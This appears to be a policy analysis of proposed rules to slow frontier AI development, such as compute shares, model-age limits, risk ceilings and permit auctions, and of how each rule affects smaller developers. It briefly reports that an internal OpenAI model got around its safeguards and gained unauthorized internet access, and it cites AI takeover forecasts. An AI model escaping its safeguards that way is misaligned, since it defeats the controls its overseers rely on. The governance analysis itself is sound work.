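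Auditors can't easily tell safety research from capability research, and many projects are both. AI Futures Project therefore suggests that companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the compute reserved for safety. If a company secretly used this compute to improve its models, it would supply all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication, such as for code that would reveal a model's design. The minimum safety share would start at about 5% of compute and rise to 25% once the system worked.

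The remaining 5% leaves A with 5 units for capability research, B with 1 and C with 0.25. A keeps as much research compute as C owns in total. The rule also widens A's relative lead over C in research compute. A had twenty times C's total compute, but it was using only 64 of its units for capability research, while C, with nobody to serve, could use all 5. The rule therefore cuts A's research compute to about a thirteenth of what it was and C's to a twentieth.

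To comply, C has to rent out its machines and find customers for 3.5 units. It could host someone else's open-weight model, if the regulator counts that as serving customers. But it would be looking for customers just when A had 51 extra units of its own to fill. Buying more chips wouldn't help much, because to get back to 5 units of research, C would need to own 100 units and find customers for 70 of them. This rule makes research depend on having customers, which is where A is strongest.

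Publication, by contrast, helps challengers more than anything else in the option does. When the project forecast the rule's effects, it assumed that the safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent directly on them. If developers published all of that benefit and everyone could use it, each would gain the combined spillover from all three, equivalent to 6.25 units. A would have 11.25 units' worth of research and C 6.5, so A's lead over C would shrink from twenty to one to less than two to one. This is an upper bound, since A would seek exceptions for its most useful findings and C might lack the compute to apply them.

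A rule could also have labs take compute for safety research from their customers instead of from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice for a single lab. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking the compute from customers, with more of it early on, lowers the chance to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. Such a rule would reduce A's sales and leave C's research alone. But it wouldn't slow the frontier, and a model with one lab can't show how customers would move between rivals.

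### Repairs for small developers

One fix is to let a developer without customers do more safety research instead. C could then obey the law, but it would still have only 0.25 units to catch up with.

To compare other repairs, we need a rough idea of how much research compute matters. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

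labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labor stays the same, cutting research compute to a twentieth slows progress by a factor of 20^0.45, or about 3.9. The table applies the formula to the three developers, assuming that each would gain 4 points a month without a rule and that B, like A, uses 64% of its compute for capability research.

| Rule | Research compute of A, B and C | A's score after a year | B and C reach 100 in month |
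|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 64, 12.8, 5 | 148 | 6 and 12 |
| 5% of each developer's compute | 5, 1, 0.25 | 115 | 19 and 46 |
| 15% of each developer's compute | 15, 3, 0.75 | 125 | 12 and 28 |
| 5 units free, then 5% of the rest | 9.75, 5.75, 5 | 121 | 9 and 12 |
| At most 5 units each | 5, 5, 5 | 115 | 9 and 12 |

These figures are crude because the formula ignores what challengers gain by copying and treats labor as fixed, although AI systems now do part of the research and need compute themselves. The formula still shows that the 5% share badly disadvantages C, which would take nearly four years to reach A's current level.

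Larsen and Dean propose the 15% limit without the customer minimum. C could then comply easily by putting the rest of its compute into safety research, but it would still fall far behind schedule. They estimate that starting their limit in January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year.

A free allowance helps C much more. If every developer may use 5 units as it likes and 5% of anything beyond that, C loses nothing, but A gets nearly twice the research compute it would have under the plain 5% share. A flat limit of 5 units per developer avoids this. A advances as slowly as under the 5% share, C reaches 100 on time, and B gets there about three months late.

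The flat limit has problems too. A could multiply its allowance by splitting into several companies, and a regulator would have to lower the limit as training methods improved. Once C approached the frontier, it would have less to copy, so it probably couldn't keep gaining 4 points a month. A regulator that wanted to cap the industry's total compute would also have to offset C's units with cuts elsewhere.

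The allowance shouldn't depend on a company's past size, whatever level is chosen. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests, as one possible stopgap, limiting research compute to 10% of compute spending at the end of 2026. If that limit were applied to each company separately, it would hold C's research compute at about half a unit however much C grew.

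A tax would be more gradual. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a hard cap on research compute with a progressive tax below it. C would face no sudden penalty for growing past a threshold. But A earns forty times B's revenue with five times B's research compute, so it can afford eight times as much tax per unit of compute. Unless the rates rose very steeply, the tax would burden B more than A.

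All these rules depend on accurate measurement, because a company could do forbidden research on machines the auditors don't know about. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) therefore argues that nearly every limit on the inputs to AI research needs audited accounts of how companies use their compute. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the fuller version of the November proposal, suggests that auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive them. If that means 6% of a company's compute, A could hide 6 units, which is more than C owns and more than the whole research share that a 5% rule allows. Leicht also thinks that limits on inputs are easy to measure but fairly easy to game. The same percentage error hides far more compute at a large company, so auditors should spend most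 of their time on A.

### Doing AI research with older models

The third option limits which AI models companies may use for AI research, without restricting compute. In the AI Futures Project's example, only models trained at least nine months earlier could conduct or assist AI research. Auditors would read records of each model's activity and decide whether it counted as AI research. Ideally, safety work and testing would be exempt.

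Compared with minimum shares of compute, this rule would allow faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones, where the group thinks extra time is worth more. It would also have the most effect if AI had begun to improve itself very quickly. People who doubt that this will happen might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect.

The effect on challengers depends heavily on whose old models the rule lets a developer use. With progress of 4 points a month, A's best nine-month-old model scores 64, B's scores 40 and C's 16. If anybody may use any model that is old enough, and A still sells its old ones, all three do their research with a 64-point assistant. A loses the advantage of having the best research tool, and B and C can catch up more easily. But elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, mention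 another version, in which a developer may use only AI that is no more capable than what it had itself trained by the earlier date. That would leave A with 64 points, B with 40 and C with 16, so A would keep its advantage. A legislator might not notice the difference between the two versions.

Even under the better wording, A could refuse to let competitors use its old models for research. Competitors could still use open-weight models. If these trail the frontier by four months, as Epoch AI estimates, a nine-month-old one would score about 48, better than any model of their own that B or C could use. A law could also require a developer to offer competitors any model it uses for its own research, at least after the model is nine months old.

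Elifland and romeo think limits on research compute are about as good as rules on model age, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Combining them makes sense for competition if the compute limit is flat, because A would then lose both of its research advantages.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

The fourth option is to cap the risk itself. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company's activities over the coming period would cause an irreversible catastrophe. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a ceiling. AI Futures Project gives 1% a month as an example.

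The group assumes a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed, over a critical period of 1.5 years, and supposes that good regulation could reduce this to about 40% without letting China overtake. Three frontier companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries an independent 1% risk, the total risk is 1 − 0.99^54, or 42%, which is close to the target. But regulation would presumably lengthen the period. Over 30 months, the same 1% limit would produce a total risk of 60%, so the monthly limit would have to be lower. The group concedes that even 1% is enormously high, and contrasts it with American aviation rules that allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

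The arithmetic can also be used to argue against new entrants. If six companies each ran a 1% risk each month for 18 months, the total risk would be 66%. To get back to 40%, the regulator would have to cut every company's ceiling to about 0.5%. Every developer that reached the frontier would therefore use up part of a fixed risk budget, and A could sincerely ask the regulator to keep B out. A model as weak as C's might carry almost no risk, so C could advance freely for a while, but it would face difficulty as it approached the level at which A was already allowed to operate.

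The project prefers this option in principle because it rewards caution directly. A company could lower its assessed risk by choosing a safer but less efficient design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved, and then go faster elsewhere. A fixed share of compute offers no such reward, and most of the extra time it provides comes at low levels of capability, where that time is less useful. But an assessor's judgment is hard to verify. An official who dislikes a company can pressure the assessors, and it would be hard to prove that their estimate was biased. A bribed official could also overlook forbidden use of compute, but investigators could prove that more easily.

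The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June shows that the government could plausibly act against a single company. Numerical rules protect developers better from this kind of favoritism. Such rules can still favor the largest company, as the 5% share does, but B and C can see that in the bill and campaign against it before it passes. It would be much harder for them to find the bias in a confidential estimate that their risk is 1.2% and A's is 0.9%.

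Opinions on this tradeoff have shifted. In August, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, was most interested in the fourth option, though he also liked a minimum share for safety. By the end of November, the project was publishing arguments against relying on risk judgments for now. Westover warns that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so assessors would fall back on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let progress continue. They might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. This argument seems right for now, but a ceiling on risk may become the better rule once assessors can show that their estimates are reliable.

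### Limits on release alone

A government could also restrict only the release of new models, without restricting research or training. That would do little to slow the frontier, because A could keep training and use its best models internally. Westover objects that thieves can steal a model or the methods behind it even if the company never sells it. He adds that a rule against dangerous releases gives companies a reason to keep their models private, so outsiders would know less about what AI can do.

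A pause on releases harms competition more than many stricter rules would. Suppose nobody may release a new model for a year. After twelve months, A has a 148-point model in its data centers, B has one at 124 and C has one at 100. Customers can still buy only A's old model at 100 and B's at 76, while C has nothing to sell. After month 6, B has a better model than A's best product but can't sell it. When the year ends, A's best product jumps from 100 points to 148. A ban on releasing models above 100 would be fairer, since B and C could at least release models up to A's present level.

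A release limit that one company adopts alone has the opposite effect, since it leaves the market open to rivals. Anthropic adopted such a limit when it paused general release of its new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause is to last until the company has better filters for detecting misuse, and that some launches have already slipped.

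### Amodei's speed limit and pacing principles

The law that Amodei outlined in his November essay combines several of these approaches. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release.

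The speed limit is a waiting period, similar to the nine-month rule but milder. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, though an agency could lengthen it substantially. If A's models improve by 4 points a month, the initial wait would leave its researchers working with a model 8 to 12 points behind their newest one, compared with 36 points under the nine-month rule.

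Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasts that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. If B were far enough behind to be exempt, two months would be a third of its six-month deficit. That is a real gain from a fairly modest rule, and a longer wait would increase it.

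The pacing principle would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Like a ceiling on risk, it depends on judgment, and Lifland would rather limit research compute. Amodei tries to address favoritism by calling for decisions to follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", which would improve on the June order. But an open process can still set a standard that only A can meet. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work, while C may not have 100 staff in total.

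Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he rejects the idea that obeying AI regulation should shield a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Both policies would keep A from using a weak federal law as protection, but they would also cost B more than A in proportion to revenue.

### Anthropic's own delay

Without waiting for Congress, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January. OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training,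 urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

Forecasts by Lifland and his colleagues suggest that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, mainly because research continues in the meantime. They suspect that this estimate is slightly too low. It conflicts with Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may still be right about the commercial cost, since customers could get the next model six weeks late even if work on its successors hardly slowed. Challengers would gain much less ground than they would from a complete stop. If A stopped completely for six weeks, B would make up 6 of the 24 points between them, compared with less than half a point in three days.

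Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security work. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. Lifland expects that keeping it up throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of most white-collar work by four weeks, which is more than the postponed training run achieves.

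Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait absurdly small. He supposes that humans would lose control after six more generations of models and that progress stops completely during each wait. Even on those generous assumptions, six waits would delay the loss of control by only 84 days. He also criticizes Anthropic for refusing to adopt the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone unless its competitors do the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) also contrasts the two waits, and attributes the difference to pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their initial price the week before, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's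 trading is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have expected the company to lose its lead by waiting 14 days.

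## Sharing out a capped amount of training compute

A government could cap the total compute that developers may use for training and hand out permits that add up to the cap. Any compute that one developer used under the cap would then be unavailable to the others. Waiting periods and research limits, by contrast, apply to each developer separately. Rules on how each developer divides its own compute, such as the minimum shares proposed by the AI Futures Project, also don't shift compute from one company to another.

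### Why a permit is worth money

Developers A, B and C own 125 units of compute between them. If the cap is 50 units, and an extra unit of training would earn A $500 million a year more than it costs to run, A would pay up to $500 million a year for one more permit. At that price the 50 permits are worth $25 billion a year, and a government that gives them away has to decide who receives the $25 billion.

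The simplest rule is to give each developer permits in proportion to the compute it already has. Developer A gets 40 permits, B gets 8 and C gets 2. A's permits are worth $20 billion, half its annual revenue.

Free permits don't keep prices down for customers either. A company that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it, so it counts the permit as a cost even if it got the permit for free. When European power companies received free carbon permits, they charged their customers for them anyway. Jos Sijm, Karsten Neuhoff and Yihsu Chen estimated in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006) that German and Dutch companies passed on 60% to 100% of the permits' market value.

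### Ozone-depleting chemicals

When the United States began to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and foam, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave each producer a quota in proportion to its 1986 output. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, required countries to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels from July 1989 and halve it within ten years. According to eCFR's *Apportionment of baseline production allowances for class I controlled substances*, four companies held all the production rights for the five main CFCs. DuPont had half of them by weight and Allied-Signal a quarter.

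The EPA knew that its quotas for ozone-depleting chemicals might bring windfall profits and concentrate market power in a few companies. Hembra (1989) quoted the agency's admission of this in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals and Legal Issues*, testimony to Congress for its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The agency also feared that producers would delay substitutes, because the old product would earn more as it became scarce. It chose quotas over fees and auctions partly because a court might call those taxes, which only Congress can impose. Officials estimated the added profits at $7.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*.

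Congress then taxed the chemicals from January 1990. Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* puts the rate for the most common CFCs at $1.67 a pound in 1992 and $3.35 in 1993. It also reports that the tax on all the chemicals raised $580 million and $757 million in those years. Revenue had been $360 million in 1990 and passed $1 billion in 1994, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR). While the cap fixes how much producers can sell, buyers have already bid the price up, so a tax like this comes mostly out of the producers' windfall.

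But the tax did not redistribute the quotas. A similar tax on AI permits could recover much of A's $20 billion without giving C any more permits, and C would have to pay the tax on its own 2 permits with investors' money.

The phase-out offers little evidence about entry into CFC production, since few companies want to build a plant for a product that governments are abolishing. Companies competed over substitutes instead, and the quota holders did well. Hembra reported that DuPont was planning commercial production of three alternatives and that Allied-Signal expected to spend over $250 million on CFC research over ten years. The delay that the EPA feared isn't obvious in the record, although the tax and a faster phase-out schedule also pushed producers toward substitutes. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that DuPont supported the ban partly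 because it expected to profit from the replacements.

The EPA treated newcomers better when it came to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later family of refrigerants. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021) set up transferable allowances to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Established companies received allowances based on their three best years between 2011 and 2019, but the agency also gave some to new entrants. ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Allowances and Penalties for 2025* reports that the 2025 allowances for entrants went to those that had already received them as entrants in March 2022. A company founded in 2024 would therefore have had to buy allowances. An AI developer can go from nothing to the frontier in two or three years, so a reserve that opens only once would soon protect the entrants it had admitted from newer ones.

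### The European reserve for new plants

The European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps the carbon dioxide from power stations and heavy industry. At first governments gave nearly all the permits away, mostly based on past emissions, and kept some back for new entrants. For the period from 2013 to 2020 the EU set aside 5% of all permits, about 780 million. It used 300 million of these to subsidize clean-energy projects and kept the other 480 million for entrants, who claimed less than half of them.

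In this system, any new plant counts as a new entrant, whoever owns it, so a steelmaker with ten plants could draw on the reserve for its eleventh. For much of the system's history, a large expansion of an old plant also counted. If an AI law copied this definition, A could open a data center and collect permits meant for C.

Research on the reserve has mostly examined what companies built rather than whether new companies entered the market. In *New Entrant and Closure Provisions: How Do They Distort?* (2008), A. Denny Ellerman argued that giving free permits to new plants and withdrawing them from plants that closed subsidized capacity and would leave Europe with too much of it. Michael Pahle, Lin Fan and Wolf-Peter Schill found a worse effect in *How Emission Certificate Allocations Distort Fossil Investments* (2011). Germany gave new coal plants more free permits than new gas plants because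 coal emits more, which made coal more attractive to investors. The reserve therefore lowered the cost of entry but favored the most polluting plants. An AI reserve that gave permits in proportion to the size of an entrant's planned training run would make the same mistake, which a fixed number of permits per entrant would avoid.

### Airport slots

An airport slot is permission to land or take off at a crowded airport at a set time. Under EU rules dating from 1993, an airline that uses a series of slots at least 80% of the time keeps the series for the next equivalent season. Slots that airlines lose or give back go into a pool, and new entrants have first claim on half of it. A new entrant is an airline that would still have fewer than five slots at the airport that day if it got the slot it requested.

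These rules do little for entrants at the most popular airports, where the pool is nearly empty because airlines take care not to lose slots. In early 2020, when the pandemic emptied their planes, some airlines flew them anyway to keep their slots, until the EU suspended the requirement to use them. The threshold also keeps entrants small. An airline gets priority only for its first two daily round trips, which is hardly enough to challenge a carrier with hundreds of slots. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2018 that the system tends to favor incumbents.

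From 1986 the US government let airlines buy and sell domestic slots at four busy airports, and it gave about 5% of the slots by lottery to airlines with few or none. In *Barriers to Entry Continue to Limit Competition in Several Key Domestic Markets* (1996), the GAO reported that American and United raised their joint share of slots at Chicago O'Hare from 66% to 87% in ten years, while the share held by airlines founded after deregulation fell from 6% to 1%. Mergers and bankruptcies explain part of this, and O'Hare was a hub for both of the big carriers, but the right to trade didn't help entrants keep their slots.

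Use-it-or-lose-it conditions would stop A from hoarding AI permits it doesn't need. They might also lead A to run pointless training jobs, as the airlines flew empty planes, and an auditor would find those jobs harder to recognize than an empty plane.

### Dividing 50 units

With 10% of the cap reserved for entrants, C gets 5 permits. A and B split the other 45 in proportion to their size, which gives A 37.5 and B 7.5. A gives up only 2.5 permits, and C can use all the compute it owns. A fourth developer would have to share the reserve with C, so the reserve should probably grow with the number of entrants.

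The table applies the same rough formula and assumptions as the earlier comparison of research limits, and counts all capability research as training.

| How the 50 units are shared | A, B and C | A's score after a year | B and C reach 100 in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 64, 12.8, 5 | 148 | 6 and 12 |
| Past share | 40, 8, 2 | 139 | 7.4 and 18 |
| 10% reserve | 37.5, 7.5, 5 | 138 | 7.6 and 12 |
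| Auction, A buys everything | 50, 0, 0 | 143 | Never |
| Auction, at most 30 each | 30, 12.8, 5 | 134 | 6 and 12 |

Allocating permits by past compute ownership cuts C's research compute by a larger percentage than A's or B's, even though every developer's permits equal 40% of the compute it owns. A and B were using only part of their compute for research, so they lose 37.5% of their research compute, while C loses 60%. If the government measured past training instead, C would get 3.1 permits. Whichever measure it picks, it should use figures from before anyone expected a cap, or developers will run extra jobs to raise their share.

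The reserve gets C back on schedule with almost no effect on the slowdown. It doesn't help B, which is too big to count as an entrant and too small to do well with an allocation based on its past share. C benefits mainly from being able to train larger models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined how many past improvements in training methods developers could have discovered under various caps, and found that even doubling a cap would have made relatively little difference to that number.

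C might also sell its permits to A. Five permits at $500 million each would bring in $2.5 billion a year for a company with no revenue, and its investors could reasonably prefer that to a gamble on the frontier. A would then have its permits back and one fewer challenger. Reserved permits should therefore return to the pool when an entrant stops using them, and leading developers shouldn't be able to buy them.

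### Auctions

An auction sends the $25 billion to the public. Bidders' history doesn't matter, so in principle C can bid on the same terms as A. But A has $40 billion in revenue, while B's entire revenue would buy only 2 permits at $500 million each.

A has another advantage besides money. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) that a monopolist will often outbid an entrant for what the entrant needs, even if both can borrow freely. Suppose A would earn $20 billion in profit on its own. If B competed, A would earn $12 billion and B $4 billion. B would pay at most $4 billion for the permits it needs to compete, while A would pay up to $8 billion to keep them from B. A can outbid B because competition lowers prices, so the two together would earn less than A would alone.

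The open auction also slows the frontier least of the four sharing rules. The cap is 50 units under every rule, but the leading developer sets the pace of the frontier, and A's score after a year is 143 if it buys all 50 units and 134 if it can buy only 30. Even a regulator that cared only about the pace of the best model would therefore have a reason to stop A from buying the whole cap.

A limit per bidder does this. If each bidder can buy at most 30 permits, A leaves 20 for B and C, who want 17.8 between them. B and C don't have to outbid A because A can't buy more, and since a few permits remain unsold, the price falls to the government's minimum. The limit could be as high as 32.2 permits and still leave enough for B and C at their present size, but it would have to come down as they grew or other bidders joined.

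Auctions of radio frequencies show how such limits can fail. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) held an auction for small companies and offered them easy credit. One of them, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion and went bankrupt, and its licenses went unused for years while the courts decided who owned them. In 2015 the FCC refused $3.3 billion in small-business discounts to two bidders because it found that Dish Network, a large satellite company, controlled them. A could likewise pay for C's permits in exchange for C's models. The limit would have to count a bidder, its investors and its close partners as one bidder, and C should pay as it uses its permits instead of promising billions in advance.

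None of these rules gives C any chips, and a permit is useless to a developer that can't rent or buy them. Publicly owned compute is one way to provide access.

### What the published proposals say about allocation

Most proposals to cap compute don't divide up a total. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, and only four specify numbers, which apply to the size of a training run or to processing speed. The strict limits on a run, above which training would be illegal, range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A limit like this is the same for everyone, so nobody has to decide who gets what, and it binds the leader first. But A could still do as many permitted runs as it can afford.

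*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) comes closest to the scheme described here. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs, and developers would trade permits. Independent evaluations would set a multiplier, so that developers with better safeguards needed fewer permits per unit of compute. The proposal mentions using auction revenue to pay for audits and safety infrastructure in poorer countries, but it includes no reserve of permits for new entrants and no limit on how many each bidder can buy. Christoph worries about frontier development concentrating in a handful of firms, yet an open auction might well speed that up.

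The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) has a cap on a far larger scale. Countries would limit growth in their total stock of computing power and robots to a factor of four a year. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) report in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that the government would sell compute permits to the highest bidder and let holders trade them freely. They are interested in permits as a way to spread the gains from AI, and an auction does serve that purpose, but it doesn't spread the permits themselves. The plan would help challengers in another way, by making developers publish their algorithms, which would leave extra compute as A's main remaining advantage.

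Countries would have the same dispute over shares as companies. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, finds no obvious way to divide the robot permits between China and the United States. China would lose part of its lead if the permits were divided by population, and the United States would object if they were divided by current holdings.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want to help small companies but would cap the compute that serves customers, because they consider a cap on development too harsh. Each company would get free allowances according to the formula

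allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the amount of computing a company does for its customers, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company would need per operation. An efficient developer would have allowances left over to sell. Bornstein and Bedi expect the sellers to be small companies, but a large developer that designs its own chips may be more efficient than a startup on rented ones. Bornstein and Bedi think it unfair to give OpenAI no more than a small newcomer, so their formula ties allowances to current size. In the example, A serves customers with 19 units and B with 3.8, so A would get five times B's allowance and C would get none. A regulator could correct this with the assistance factor, which it can set separately for each company. Bornstein and Bedi suggest lowering the factor for monopolistic conduct, and a regulator could also raise it for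 challengers. The factor would then be the most important number in the system, and companies would lobby over it.

### Where the comparison with pollution fails

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so a carbon regulator can let permits go to whoever pays most. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, which rejects a trading system for compute, points out that an operation spent on frontier research is not equivalent to one at a startup. Fifty units of compute split evenly across ten training runs may produce ten mediocre models, but the same amount spent on one run may produce a model more dangerous than any before it. Christoph favors trading partly because scarce compute would go to its most valuable uses, but the most valuable use may be that one large run.

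Saving permits for later causes a similar problem. Carbon markets allow it, usually with little harm, because carbon dioxide accumulates over decades. But if A could save half its AI permits for three years, it could start the fourth year with a training run far larger than the annual cap was meant to allow, so AI permits should expire at the end of each period.

The ozone rules weighted each chemical by the harm it did. Boroshok's tables give halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, ten times the weight of an ordinary CFC, and the tax rose with the weight. Chemists could measure these weights, which didn't depend on who made the gas. Christoph's multipliers would depend on judgments about each developer's safeguards, so they share the weaknesses of a ceiling on assessed risk. The multipliers could also undo the reserve. If evaluators gave A a multiplier of 0.8 and C one of 1.25, A's 37.5 permits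 would cover 46.9 units of training and C's 5 would cover only 4.

Unlike a carbon cap, a compute cap also loosens over time as training methods improve. If they keep improving at their estimated past rate, in eight months 50 units will be enough to train a model that takes 100 today, and the regulator will have to keep shrinking the cap to make it equally strict. Each cut shrinks C's allowance too. Once the allowance is too small to train a competitive model, C has no use for it except to sell it, so the reserve should stay at a fixed number of units when the cap shrinks.

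A separate limit on the size of any single run would deal with the worst of these differences. Enforcing it would require tracking the run instead of counting the chips in a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that developers will be able to spread one run over many sites, for example 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each, and gives 30% as an illustrative extra cost. The limit would help challengers because, if no run could use more than 5 units, C could train a model as large as any that A was allowed to build. But A could still make seven attempts for each of C's and keep the best model.

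## Giving smaller developers access to computing power

Permits and limits on training runs change what developers may do with compute, but C still has only 5 units of it. Governments can help C get more by lending out machines they own or rent, usually called public compute, or by requiring private suppliers to serve small customers on fair terms. Supporters designed both ideas mostly to speed up AI development. If governments combine them with a slowdown, either policy could give C a real chance or cancel the slowdown, depending on the terms.

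### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself.

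Frontier developers often rent their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI business 0.6 million. The ranges around these figures are wide. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use and rent the rest from cloud providers, companies that sell computing time in their data centers. CSET points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have two-thirds of the world cloud market. All three also develop AI models, so a developer may be renting from a competitor.

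If A has as much compute as OpenAI had, one unit is about 17,000 H100s and C's 5 units are about 87,000. Most startups and nearly all universities have far less.

Single sites are now much bigger than that. In November 2026 the largest by power capacity was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 followed at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

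### How investments and reservations tie up supply

The best public evidence on the contracts behind these figures is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on documents the agency compelled five companies to hand over. By early 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Much of this money returns to the investors as payment for cloud services. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. The investor gets shares and a large customer. It also takes little risk in building the data center because, as one provider noted in internal documents, it can rent the machines to someone else if the developer fails.

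Some partners also got discounts well above the advertised ones, which were already large. Google publicly offered about 56% off certain AI chips to customers who committed for three years. If A made that commitment and C paid as it went, C would pay about 2.3 times as much as A for the same chip, even without any secret deal.

One cloud provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, which it said was "driving hoarding behavior". In another document, from 2023, the provider admitted that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. FTC staff did not know whether that had changed. They studied only three partnerships and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

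Changing cloud providers is slow. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and was apparently still moving code 17 months later. Amazon and Google rent out their own chips only through their own clouds, so a developer that builds its software around those chips has to rewrite some of it to switch. Providers also learn a lot about the developers that rent from them, and at least one saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends. If C rents from a company that has a stake in A, it might reasonably worry about who else sees its financial information.

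The FTC's documents run only to September 2024, when Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Anthropic uses Amazon and Google, and it began using Colossus 2 in June 2026. The leaders have therefore escaped some exclusive contracts without any new law, but they did it by reserving even more capacity from more suppliers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A ban on exclusivity would do little for smaller developers if the leaders have booked every new data center years ahead.

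It isn't clear that leading developers have left too few chips for smaller ones. Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top labs, though their share may grow quickly. For now, smaller developers' trouble getting compute probably has more to do with price and contract length than an absolute shortage of chips. A slowdown could make it worse, because leading developers' reservations would continue even while the slowdown rule kept them from using those chips for training.

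### Public compute programs

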